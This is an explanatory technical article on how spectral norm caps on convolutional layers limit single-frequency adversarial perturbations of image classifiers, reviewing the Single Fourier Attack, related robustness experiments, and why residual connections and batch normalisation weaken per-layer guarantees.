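# Spectral norm constraints on convolutional networks as a defence against single-frequency adversarial perturbations, and their computational cost

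## Convolutional layers, singular values and small perturbations

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a series of layers, each of which recombines neighbouring values using weights learned from examples. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label. It can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one that somebody has altered too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation. Some perturbations are a single regular wave laid over the picture, and the same wave can make the network mislabel a large share of all pictures. The spectral norm constraint is meant to counter this weakness by limiting how strongly each convolutional layer can magnify a change in its input. Measuring and enforcing that limit adds computing time to training.

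### What a convolutional layer computes

The input to a convolutional layer is a feature map, an n × n grid with c numbers at each position. These numbers form c channels, each an n × n array. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. Deeper layers may have hundreds, holding quantities that the network has learned to compute.

For each output value, the layer takes a k × k patch of the input, multiplies every number in the patch (in all channels) by a weight, and adds up the products. Each output channel has its own set of weights, and the full array of weights is the kernel. With c input and c output channels, the kernel has k × k × c × c entries. The layer uses the same weights at every position of the grid, and Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) call this reuse crucial in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*.

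The size of the output depends on stride and padding. The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between one output and the next, so a stride of 2 keeps only every second output in each direction. Padding is a border added around the input. With stride 1 and no padding, a 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 4 × 4 input in only four places and returns a 2 × 2 map. For an n × n input, a k × k kernel, stride s and p rows of padding on each side, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the side of the output as (n + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1 and one row of padding therefore leaves the size of the map unchanged.

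Convolutional layers usually pad the edges of their input with zeros. Theoretical work mostly assumes circular padding instead, which takes missing values from the opposite edge. Sedghi and colleagues treat this as an approximation to what practical layers do. The two kinds of padding give different outputs only where the kernel overhangs the edge. For a 3 × 3 kernel, that is 12 per cent of the positions on a 32 × 32 map but 44 per cent on an 8 × 8 map, so there is more reason to doubt the approximation in the small maps deep inside a network.

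The layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, so it is a linear map. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. (Most layers also add a constant, the bias, but it cancels when one subtracts one output from another.) Any linear map can be written as a matrix, and Dumoulin and Visin write out the one for the 4 × 4 example. With the input unrolled into a list of 16 numbers and the output into a list of 4, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Every row holds the same nine weights, in shifted positions, and seven zeros. Layers with zero padding or larger strides can also be written as matrices. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) handles them with one matrix that inserts the border and another that slides the kernel.

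For a 32 × 32 map with 64 channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Nearly all of its roughly 4.3 billion entries are zero, and the rest come from the only 36,864 weights in a 3 × 3 kernel. Running the network doesn't require building this matrix, but theorems about matrices still apply to it.

### Singular values and the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a layer acts on a two-pixel image by replacing each pixel with twice its own value minus its neighbour's. The layer's matrix A has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). It leaves the input (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (3, −3), which is three times as long. Every other nonzero input has its length multiplied by a factor from 1 to 3. For example, (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), whose length is about 2.24.

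The vectors of length 1 form a circle, which A maps to an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 3 and 1. These lengths are the singular values of A. The input directions that A maps onto the axes of the ellipse, here (1, 1) and (1, −1), are its right singular vectors when scaled to length 1, and the directions of the axes are its left singular vectors. Every matrix has such a decomposition. Its right singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are its left ones, and the matrix maps each right singular vector to the corresponding left one multiplied by the singular value.

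The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written σ, and it is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. For A it is 3, even though no weight in A is larger than 2, because the spectral norm depends on how the weights combine. For the input (1, −1), their contributions to each output have the same sign and add up.

The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to nonlinear functions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function f as K-Lipschitz if the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than K times the distance between x and y. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. For a linear map it equals the spectral norm, because the difference between two outputs is the matrix applied to the difference between the inputs. Between its linear layers, a network usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces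 negative numbers with zero. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never increases the distance between two signals.

When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combined function is at most the product of the two separate constants. It can be much smaller, since the direction that the first function stretches most need not be the one that the second stretches most. This bound is the reason for examining layers one by one, but normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many networks, complicate that approach. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a network containing such layers can have a constant that grows exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.

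### Perturbations that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network return that label for x + r. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see by eye. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters most, and singular vectors can describe directions.

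Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The two can differ greatly in a large image. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ limit of 10 allows all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture to change by 10 at once. That perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, while changing a single value by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of 10.

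In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute adversarial examples to the way many small input changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε × m × d, which can be large in high dimensions even when ε is too small to see. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, whereas others had guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A wave changes nearly every pixel a little, so it can produce a large total change within an ℓ∞ bound, which limits only the change to each pixel.

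The 2013 work fitted each perturbation to a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one small perturbation can change the predicted label of most images. They call a perturbation v universal if its norm stays below a chosen limit and adding it changes the predicted label for at least a chosen fraction of natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that moves the image across a decision boundary, then brings the total back within the limit. They measured the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes, including images the network had already misclassified. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, the fool ratio on 50,000 photographs not used to compute v ranged from 77.8 to 93.7 per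 cent across six well-known networks.

They also tried to defend a network by continuing to train it on images that carried universal perturbations. This reduced the fool ratio of a newly computed perturbation only modestly, from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent, which is one reason to look for a defence that acts on the layers themselves.

The danger of an attack depends partly on how much the attacker has to know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the target's internals can also compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target, which is called a transferred attack. Universal perturbations transfer fairly well. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli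 and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53 per cent of labels on each of the other five networks, while one computed for GoogLeNet changed about 39 per cent on its least susceptible target. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) describes the Single Fourier Attack, a black-box attack that adds one chosen wave to every image and needs only predicted labels.

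The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the network's error and, after each step, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar levels of error, which they take as evidence that no other gradient-based attack is likely to do much better.

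Adversarial training defends a network by using the attack to perturb the training images at each step and adjusting the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. This trains the network to keep its worst-case error low for perturbations within the permitted distance. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent accuracy against strong white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and more than 64 per cent against black-box and transferred attacks.

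### Waves as building blocks of images

The two-dimensional Fourier basis is a set of waves such that every image is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. On an n × n grid there is one wave for each pair of whole numbers (u, v) from 0 to n − 1, and its value at row a and column b is exp(2πi(ua + vb)/n), where i is the square root of −1. The wave completes u cycles from top to bottom and v cycles from left to right, so the pair fixes both its frequency and its direction. The wave (0, 0) is constant, (1, 0) completes one cycle from top to bottom, and (3, 3) gives diagonal stripes. An 8 × 8 grid has 64 such waves, all perpendicular to one another.

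These waves are complex but pixels hold real numbers, so (u, v) must be combined with its mirror partner (n − u, n − v) to make a pattern that can be added to an image. The result is a cosine wave. Because of this pairing, the finest patterns occur when u and v are near n/2, not when they are largest. On the 8 × 8 grid, (4, 4) is a checkerboard, whereas (7, 0) is the partner of (1, 0) and varies just as slowly.

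A row of two pixels has only two waves, (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are the singular directions of the matrix A above, which is a small convolution with circular padding. Waves are also singular directions of full-size convolutional layers, and Tsuzuku and Sato connect this to how easily waves fool convolutional networks.

The idea of controlling σ predates their attack. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the layers of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and got 2.75 for the first convolutional layer and between 7 and 11 for the other four. They suggested penalising these bounds during training, but cautioned that while small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds do not show that any exist. The spectral norm constraint goes further than a penalty by keeping every singular value of a layer at or below a threshold. If the input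 that a layer amplifies most is a single-frequency wave, this limit should reduce the wave's effect.

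## Why a convolution amplifies single frequencies most, and the attack built on it

A convolution with circular padding cannot change the frequency of a wave. It can only scale and shift the wave, by amounts that depend on the frequency, so the input it amplifies most is a single wave. This gives an attacker a short list of patterns to try against a convolutional network, and in 2019 two groups reported that some of them work very well.

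### One channel with circular padding

In a convolutional layer with stride 1, one input channel and one output channel, the output at row a and column b is the sum of K(p, q) × x(a + p, b + q) over all p and q. Here x is the input, K is the kernel, and p and q number the kernel's rows and columns from 0.

For a one-dimensional signal, each row of this layer's matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant. For an image, the matrix consists of n × n blocks. Each block is circulant, and the blocks follow the same shifting pattern, so the whole matrix is called "doubly block circulant".

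Now let the input be the wave (u, v). Moving p rows down and q columns across multiplies its value by exp(2πi(up + vq)/n), which is the same number wherever one starts. The output is therefore the same wave, multiplied by

K̂(u, v) = the sum over all p and q of K(p, q) × exp(2πi(up + vq)/n).

This number is the Fourier transform of the kernel at frequency (u, v). The layer multiplies the wave's amplitude by the number's magnitude, and the number's angle determines how far the wave shifts sideways.

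An eigenvector of a matrix is an input that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. All n² waves are eigenvectors of the layer whatever the kernel's weights, which affect only the eigenvalues. Sedghi and colleagues prove that the singular values of the layer are the magnitudes of these eigenvalues. This holds because the waves are perpendicular to one another and remain so after the layer multiplies each by its eigenvalue, as singular vectors must. It isn't true of matrices in general.

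The layer cannot stretch a mixture of waves by more than it stretches the most amplified wave in the mixture. Since the waves are perpendicular, the squared length of a mixture is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, both before and after the layer. The squared stretch of the mixture is therefore a weighted average of the values |K̂(u, v)|² for its waves, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

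A row of four pixels is enough to check this by hand. Moving one pixel to the right multiplies the four waves, u = 0 to 3, by 1, i, −1 and −i respectively. The kernel (1, −1) subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, so K̂(u) is 1 minus the wave's multiplier. The kernel (1, 1) adds the neighbour, so K̂(u) is 1 plus the multiplier.

| u | Wave | Stretch by (1, −1) | Stretch by (1, 1) | Stretch by (1, −1), then (1, 1) |
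|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, i, −1, −i) | √2 | √2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −i, −1, i) | √2 | √2 | 2 |

The kernel (1, −1) maps a constant signal to zero and turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (2, −2, 2, −2). The kernel (1, 1) instead stretches a constant signal most and maps the alternating one to zero. A single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), contains all four waves in equal parts, so its squared stretch under (1, −1) should be the average of 0, 2, 4 and 2, which is 2. The output is (1, 0, 0, −1), whose squared length is 2.

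In two dimensions, the kernel's weights also determine which frequency it amplifies most. A 3 × 3 edge-detection kernel with 4 in the centre, −1 at the four nearest neighbours and 0 in the corners amplifies a one-pixel checkerboard most, by a factor of 8. A kernel that averages nine pixels has its strongest response to a constant image, which it leaves unchanged.

Pixel values are real, but two of the four waves in the table are complex. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) therefore uses a real-valued version of the decomposition. The real waves of one frequency, at all shifts, span a space of at most two dimensions, and a convolution maps that space to itself. A wave and its mirror partner have the same stretch factor, so the real pattern they form together is stretched by that factor too. For instance, the filter (1, −1)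 turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), which is √2 times as long.

### Several channels and several layers

A layer with c input and c output channels has a k × k slice of weights for every pair of input and output channels, and each slice has its own Fourier transform. At each frequency (u, v), the c² transform values form a c × c matrix P(u, v), called the frequency response matrix. If the input channels all carry the wave (u, v) with strengths y, then the output channels carry only that wave, and their strengths are P(u, v)y, a mix of the input strengths.

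Sedghi and colleagues show that the layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices P(u, v) taken together, which also makes them practical to compute. The most amplified input is still one wave, but now with a particular weighting across the channels. In a colour picture, that weighting can matter as much as the frequency. For example, if every filter in the first layer subtracts green from red, the layer responds strongly to a wave with opposite signs in the red and green channels but does not respond to the same wave in grey.

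Tsuzuku and Sato extend the result to networks of layers without activation functions. For a stack of stride-1 layers, the response at each frequency is the product of the layers' matrices P(u, v). The singular directions of the whole stack are therefore also single waves, each with weights across the input channels.

The frequency that a stack of layers amplifies most need not be the one that any single layer amplifies most, as the last column of the table shows. The kernels (1, −1) and (1, 1) each have a spectral norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4. But each kernel removes the frequency that the other amplifies most. Together they amplify no input by more than a factor of 2, and they reach that maximum midway between those two frequencies. Inspecting the first layer of a deep network is therefore not enough to find the frequency to which the network is most vulnerable.

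Two other common components leave the frequencies separate. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which adds the identity matrix to P(u, v). Batch normalisation rescales each channel with statistics gathered during training. These statistics are fixed in the finished network, so the step multiplies each channel by a constant, which Tsuzuku and Sato absorb into the convolution before it.

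### Stride, ReLU and max-pooling

A stride of s thins out the output grid, and on the thinner grid different waves can look identical. With a stride of 2, only the first and third values of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) remain, and these are 1 and 1 in both cases. Two waves coincide in this way when their frequencies differ by a multiple of n/s in each direction. (The conference version of Tsuzuku and Sato's paper prints the condition with s in place of n/s, and the version with full proofs corrects it.)

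When s divides n, each singular direction of the layer is a combination of waves from one such group of s² waves. A stride of 2 therefore mixes four frequencies, and the input the layer amplifies most can be a mixture. For example, a layer that only keeps the first and third of four pixels preserves the length of (1, 0, 1, 0). This input is the average of the two waves just mentioned, and the layer shortens either of them alone by a factor of √2. The same result applies to average pooling, which replaces a patch with its mean, because it is a kind of convolution.

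ReLU breaks the argument because it can turn one frequency into two, as when it maps (1, −1, 1, −1) to (1, 0, 1, 0). Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, also creates new frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato concede that the linear approximation may be poor in deep networks, and expect only that some waves will still disturb the hidden features a great deal.

Their propositions also don't establish that an amplified wave changes the label. Many classifiers average each channel over all positions just before the final decision. In a purely linear network with circular padding and stride 1, any wave except the constant one would average to zero at that point, however much the layers had amplified it, so it could not change the label. The attack on such a classifier therefore depends on the nonlinearity that the theory leaves out. For example, ReLU turns the wave (1, -1, 1, -1),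 which averages to 0, into (1, 0, 1, 0), which averages to 1/2. The linear theory gives a reason to try waves, but the evidence that they fool networks has to come from experiments.

### The Single Fourier Attack

The attacker picks a frequency (u, v) and a size ε. The Single Fourier Attack (SFA) then adds ε times the sum of two terms to each colour channel of every image: the wave (u, v) multiplied by 1 + i, and the wave (−u, −v) multiplied by 1 − i. The two terms are complex conjugates, so their sum is a real cosine wave, shifted by an eighth of a cycle. Finally, SFA clips the pixel values to the permitted range. Because it adds the same wave to all three colour channels, it does not search for the worst weighting across channels, which exists according to the theory.

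The attacker has only the frequency left to choose. For each candidate frequency, the attacker submits a batch of images with and without the wave and counts how many labels change. SFA needs only two whole numbers, whereas the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues need a separate value for every pixel and colour.

Trying every frequency is practical for small images but less so for large ones. Once each wave is paired with its mirror partner, a 32 × 32 image has 514 distinct frequencies and a 224 × 224 image has 25,090. With 100 test pictures per frequency, that makes about 50,000 queries for the smaller size and 2.5 million for the larger. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation as a shortcut, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial and works best when neighbouring candidates give similar results.

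A layer with a small kernel that responds strongly to one frequency is likely to respond strongly to neighbouring frequencies too. K̂(u, v) is a sum of only k² terms, none of which involves a shift of more than k − 1 pixels, so it changes slowly from one frequency to the next. To check this, Tsuzuku and Sato trained single 3 × 3 layers on a 32 × 32 grid to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave, and found that the layers also responded strongly to waves at neighbouring frequencies.

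Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, call SFA more practical than other black-box attacks that rely on queries, because it uses only the knowledge that the target is a convolutional network. This slightly overstates its practicality, because the attacker still needs labels to choose the frequency. The claim would be fair if one frequency worked on many networks, and the experiments on large photographs provide some evidence on this.

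### Fool ratios in the 2019 experiments

Tsuzuku and Sato first tested four kinds of convolutional network: LeNet, a small early design, and the deeper WideResNet, VGG and DenseNet. They used five datasets of small images, showing handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects in ten or a hundred classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each pair of network and dataset, they measured the fool ratio of every frequency on one batch of images, then evaluated the most effective frequency. The table gives the fool ratio in per cent, with the figure for random noise under the same ℓ∞ limit in brackets.

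| Dataset and limit | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30/255 | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30/255 | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

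A classifier that guessed at random would change its label about 90 per cent of the time with ten classes and 99 per cent with a hundred. The WideResNet figures of 82.3 and 93.7 per cent are not far below these. The comparison with noise slightly favours the wave, which has more energy than uniform noise within the same limits (its Euclidean length is about 1.2 times as great), but this can't explain the gap between 8.1 and 82.3 per cent.

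The results vary across datasets and networks, though. On MNIST, the attack has little effect on three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the highly standardised digits make it easy for a network to learn the true signal. On SVHN, VGG has a fool ratio of zero, while the other three networks range from 50.5 to 90.8 per cent. The zero may reflect real robustness, but a network that gave every picture the same label would also score zero.

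Tsuzuku and Sato also observe that LeNet and DenseNet were more robust than the others, and they attribute this to max-pooling, which mixes frequencies in a way their theory does not cover. This explanation is weak because the standard VGG design also contains max-pooling layers, yet VGG has the highest fool ratio in the table.

The test on large photographs used ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels and applied the same wave to every image and all four networks. With a limit of 10/255, the wave changed 34.6 per cent of labels for GoogLeNet, 36.8 for DenseNet, 38.7 for ResNet-50 and 49.7 for VGG-16, while random noise changed between 8.2 and 11.5 per cent. At 20/255, the wave changed 62.3 to 76.3 per cent and the noise 14.9 to 19.7. The wave's frequency was chosen because it had the highest average fool ratio over these same four networks, so the test shows that several architectures are vulnerable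 to the same frequency, but not that the wave would also fool an architecture that had not been queried.

At 10/255, the best ready-made perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored 45.5 to 64.8 per cent, beating the single-frequency attack on every network by 11 to 19 percentage points. Tsuzuku and Sato call the two methods comparable. The gap seems modest given that the single-frequency attack requires no model of one's own and no training images.

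Replacing each value of the wave with its sign raised the fool ratio at 10/255 on all four networks, most of all on GoogLeNet, from 34.6 to 44.1 per cent. At 20/255 it lowered the ratio slightly on two of them. The signed pattern has sharp steps, so it is no longer a single frequency, but it changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, and its Euclidean norm is about 1.4 times that of the original wave.

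Two controls test whether waves are special. In the first, Tsuzuku and Sato changed one pixel at a time, adding the full range of 255/255 and clipping the result. The fool ratio was almost zero in every setting. The comparison is reasonably fair on CIFAR, where a wave of height 10/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.5 and a change to one pixel in all three colours has a length of at most 1.7. A well-chosen wave therefore does far more harm than a single-pixel change of similar length.

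The second control was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a network in which every unit connects to every input and no weights repeat across positions. In most cases it was not especially sensitive to any region of frequencies and withstood waves better than the convolutional networks. This supports the idea that convolution itself causes the weakness, but only one perceptron design was tested, and it also differed from the other networks in depth.

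Existing attacks seem to exploit the same weakness, although they were not designed to. Tsuzuku and Sato took the Fourier transforms of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for six ImageNet networks. The perturbations were strong in the low and middle frequencies to which Tsuzuku and Sato's own ImageNet networks were sensitive. On the smaller datasets, the pair examined the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Its perturbations were concentrated almost entirely in the frequencies they had identified as weak spots using SFA.

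### High or intermediate frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, arrived at nearly the same attack at the same time while studying why some training methods make a classifier robust to noise but worse in fog. They made Fourier heat maps by adding one wave of fixed ℓ2 norm, with a random sign, to each test image and plotting the classifier's error at the position of the wave's frequency.

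A normally trained WideResNet, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with single-frequency waves of norm 4, was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The same was true of a ResNet-50 tested on the whole ImageNet validation set. Some waves of norm 15.7 reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 per cent to below 30 per cent. Some waves of norm 24 reduced it to below 10 per cent, and the pictures remained recognisable.

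This appears to contradict Tsuzuku and Sato, who report that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Most of the conflict arises because Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet heat map covers only the central 63 × 63 of the 224 × 224 frequencies, about 8 per cent of them. It stops at 31 cycles across the image, while the finest possible pattern has 112. "All but the lowest" therefore means all but the lowest within that square, which is roughly the range Tsuzuku and Sato call low and middle.

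The full ImageNet map in Yin and colleagues' appendix, for waves with a norm of 40, shows an error of at least 95 per cent in a large area around the centre, where they plot the lowest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato plot the highest frequencies in the centre, so the two sets of maps are easy to misread side by side. On ImageNet, both groups found the main weakness well below the highest frequencies.

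CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a wave can have at most 16 cycles from edge to edge, which would be fairly coarse on an ImageNet photograph. A norm of 4 also gives a stronger wave, with a height of at least 26/255 compared with 10/255 in Tsuzuku and Sato, and a stronger wave will fool a network at more frequencies.

There is no reason to expect all networks to be most sensitive to the same frequencies, since the stretch factors depend on the learned weights. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity using the Fourier transform of a model's gradient with respect to its input. They found that models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

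Yin and colleagues had already found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy images both made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. In a separate test with noise from a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. They attribute these differences to the information the networks use. A model can get more than half of ImageNet right from high-frequency detail that people can barely see, and training with noise makes it ignore that detail.

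Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for the normally trained network but were concentrated more in the low frequencies for the adversarially trained one. Filtering out high frequencies is thus a poor defence, because an attacker who searches the low frequencies will find errors there too.

In one of their experiments, robustness to individual waves did not carry over to a disturbance composed of the same frequencies, which is a reason not to read too much into a heat map. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but much worse at recognising objects in fog. At the highest severity its accuracy was 46 per cent, against 74 per cent for the normally trained network.

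### Later measurements

Networks seem to acquire their sensitivity to particular waves in training. Daniely and Mehalel study convolutions with random Gaussian weights, as at the start of training. If the layer has enough channels, and sufficiently more input than output channels, then with probability at least 0.99 all its singular values lie between two positive constants that do not depend on the grid size. Its maximum amplification then differs between frequencies by at most a constant factor, though the theorem does not give the constants.

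They also prove that such random networks have adversarial perturbations of nearly the smallest possible length, which a single gradient step can find. They assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a constant number of layers. So a network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when it amplifies no single wave unusually, and a defence against waves does not necessarily protect against other adversarial examples.

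Most of the direct evidence on trained networks dates from 2019. Nobody appears to have published SFA fool ratios for current convolutional networks or transformers in 2025 or 2026. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement, heat maps for vision transformers drawn by Yin and colleagues' method, but it gives no table of error rates by frequency.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and relates them through a mechanism called attention. With patches of that width, the first step amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. Tsuzuku and Sato's result on stride implies that the singular directions of this convolution can mix 256 frequencies, so the theory gives little reason to expect a single wave to be the worst input.

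The training method changes how transformers respond to different frequencies as well. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on blurry, low-resolution pictures first and full-resolution ones later. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on pictures with altered contrast from 51.5 to 55.2 per cent but lowered it on pictures with Gaussian noise from 32.1 to 29.6 per cent. In another experiment, they added noise to random patches of the training pictures, and accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 21.7 to 48.7 per cent.

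*The Shape of Events* (2026) instead compares ImageNet classifiers under noise from a band of frequencies. Such noise contains many waves with random strengths and positions, so it is a gentler test than a single wave chosen by an attacker. A model trained to favour edges had a clear advantage over the other model under high-frequency noise, but noise in the lower half of the frequency range affected both about equally.

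*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, a model that takes both pictures and text. The test includes contrast sensitivity, a measure from human vision research of how faint a pattern of a given frequency can be before the viewer misses it. With noise of equal strength in every band, both versions lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where their contrast sensitivity was highest.

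## What a cap on each layer guarantees for the whole network

A perturbation δ in the input of a convolutional layer changes the output by at most σ‖δ‖. When δ is a single wave at frequency (u, v) and the padding is circular, the change is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest singular value of P(u, v), which may be well below σ. Capping σ also caps this singular value at all n² frequencies, so an attacker who switches to another wave still cannot make the layer amplify it by more than the cap.

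A label depends on every layer, though, and a guarantee about the label needs a limit for the whole network.

### Multiplying through the layers

A plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs can scale the difference between two inputs by at most the product of the convolutions' spectral norms, since ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ten layers, each capped at 0.5, would shrink any difference to less than a thousandth of its length.

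Skip connections can raise the bound for a residual network above 1 even when every convolution is capped below 1. A typical block computes x + g(x), where g consists of two convolutions with a ReLU between them. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The skip connection has a constant of 1, so with both convolutions capped at 0.5 and no normalisation, the block's constant is at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The ReLU that usually follows the addition doesn't raise this bound. Eight such blocks in a row have a constant of at most 1.25⁸, or about 5.96.

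The bound depends steeply on the threshold. Kanai and colleagues tried five thresholds in their experiments, and the same arithmetic gives very different results for them:

| Cap on each convolution | Bound for one block | Bound for eight blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.0008 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 10 | 101 | about 10¹⁶ |

A cap of 1 prevents all amplification in a plain stack of layers, but it still allows each block in a residual network to double a perturbation.

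The skip connection also limits how much the difference between two inputs can shrink. With a cap of 0.5, g can cancel at most a quarter of that difference, so at least three-quarters of it remains after the addition. The caps limit a wave's growth without filtering it out.

### Batch normalisation can undo the cap

Most residual networks place batch normalisation after each convolution. Once the network is trained, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, γ/√(s² + ε), where γ is a learned scale, s² is the variance of the channel's values recorded during training, and ε here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This factor has no built-in upper limit.

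If a cap forces a layer to halve all its weights, the layer's outputs and their recorded standard deviation s also halve. Batch normalisation divides by s, which restores the outputs to their old size, so the network computes the same function as before, apart from the effect of ε. For example, if a layer capped at 0.5 produces channels with a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ is 1, the normalisation multiplies them by 20, and the convolution and normalisation together can have a norm of 10. Eight blocks built from such pairs belong in the bottom row of the table, even though every convolution meets the cap of 0.5.

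Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) object in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that normalisation layers cancel the effect of earlier methods that regularised only the weights. The same objection applies to Kanai and colleagues, who used ResNet-18, which has eight blocks with batch normalisation, and constrained only the convolution filters. The figure of 5.96 is therefore not a guarantee for their networks. They also standardised the CIFAR images after adding the perturbation. Because pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, this step alone enlarges a wave roughly fourfold before it reaches the first layer.

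Batch normalisation cannot fully undo the effect of clipping. Clipping lowers only the singular values above the threshold, so it changes their proportions as well as their overall size. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a single factor, which is the same for all frequencies. If clipping has removed a peak in a channel's response at one frequency, this factor can enlarge the whole response but cannot restore the peak. A cap on the convolutions alone may therefore still make a network less sensitive to its worst wave relative to other inputs, although it sets no firm limit on the network's sensitivity to any of them. Sedghi and colleagues found that clipping lowered test error even in networks with batch normalisation, which also suggests that some of its effect remains, though test error on clean images doesn't measure robustness.

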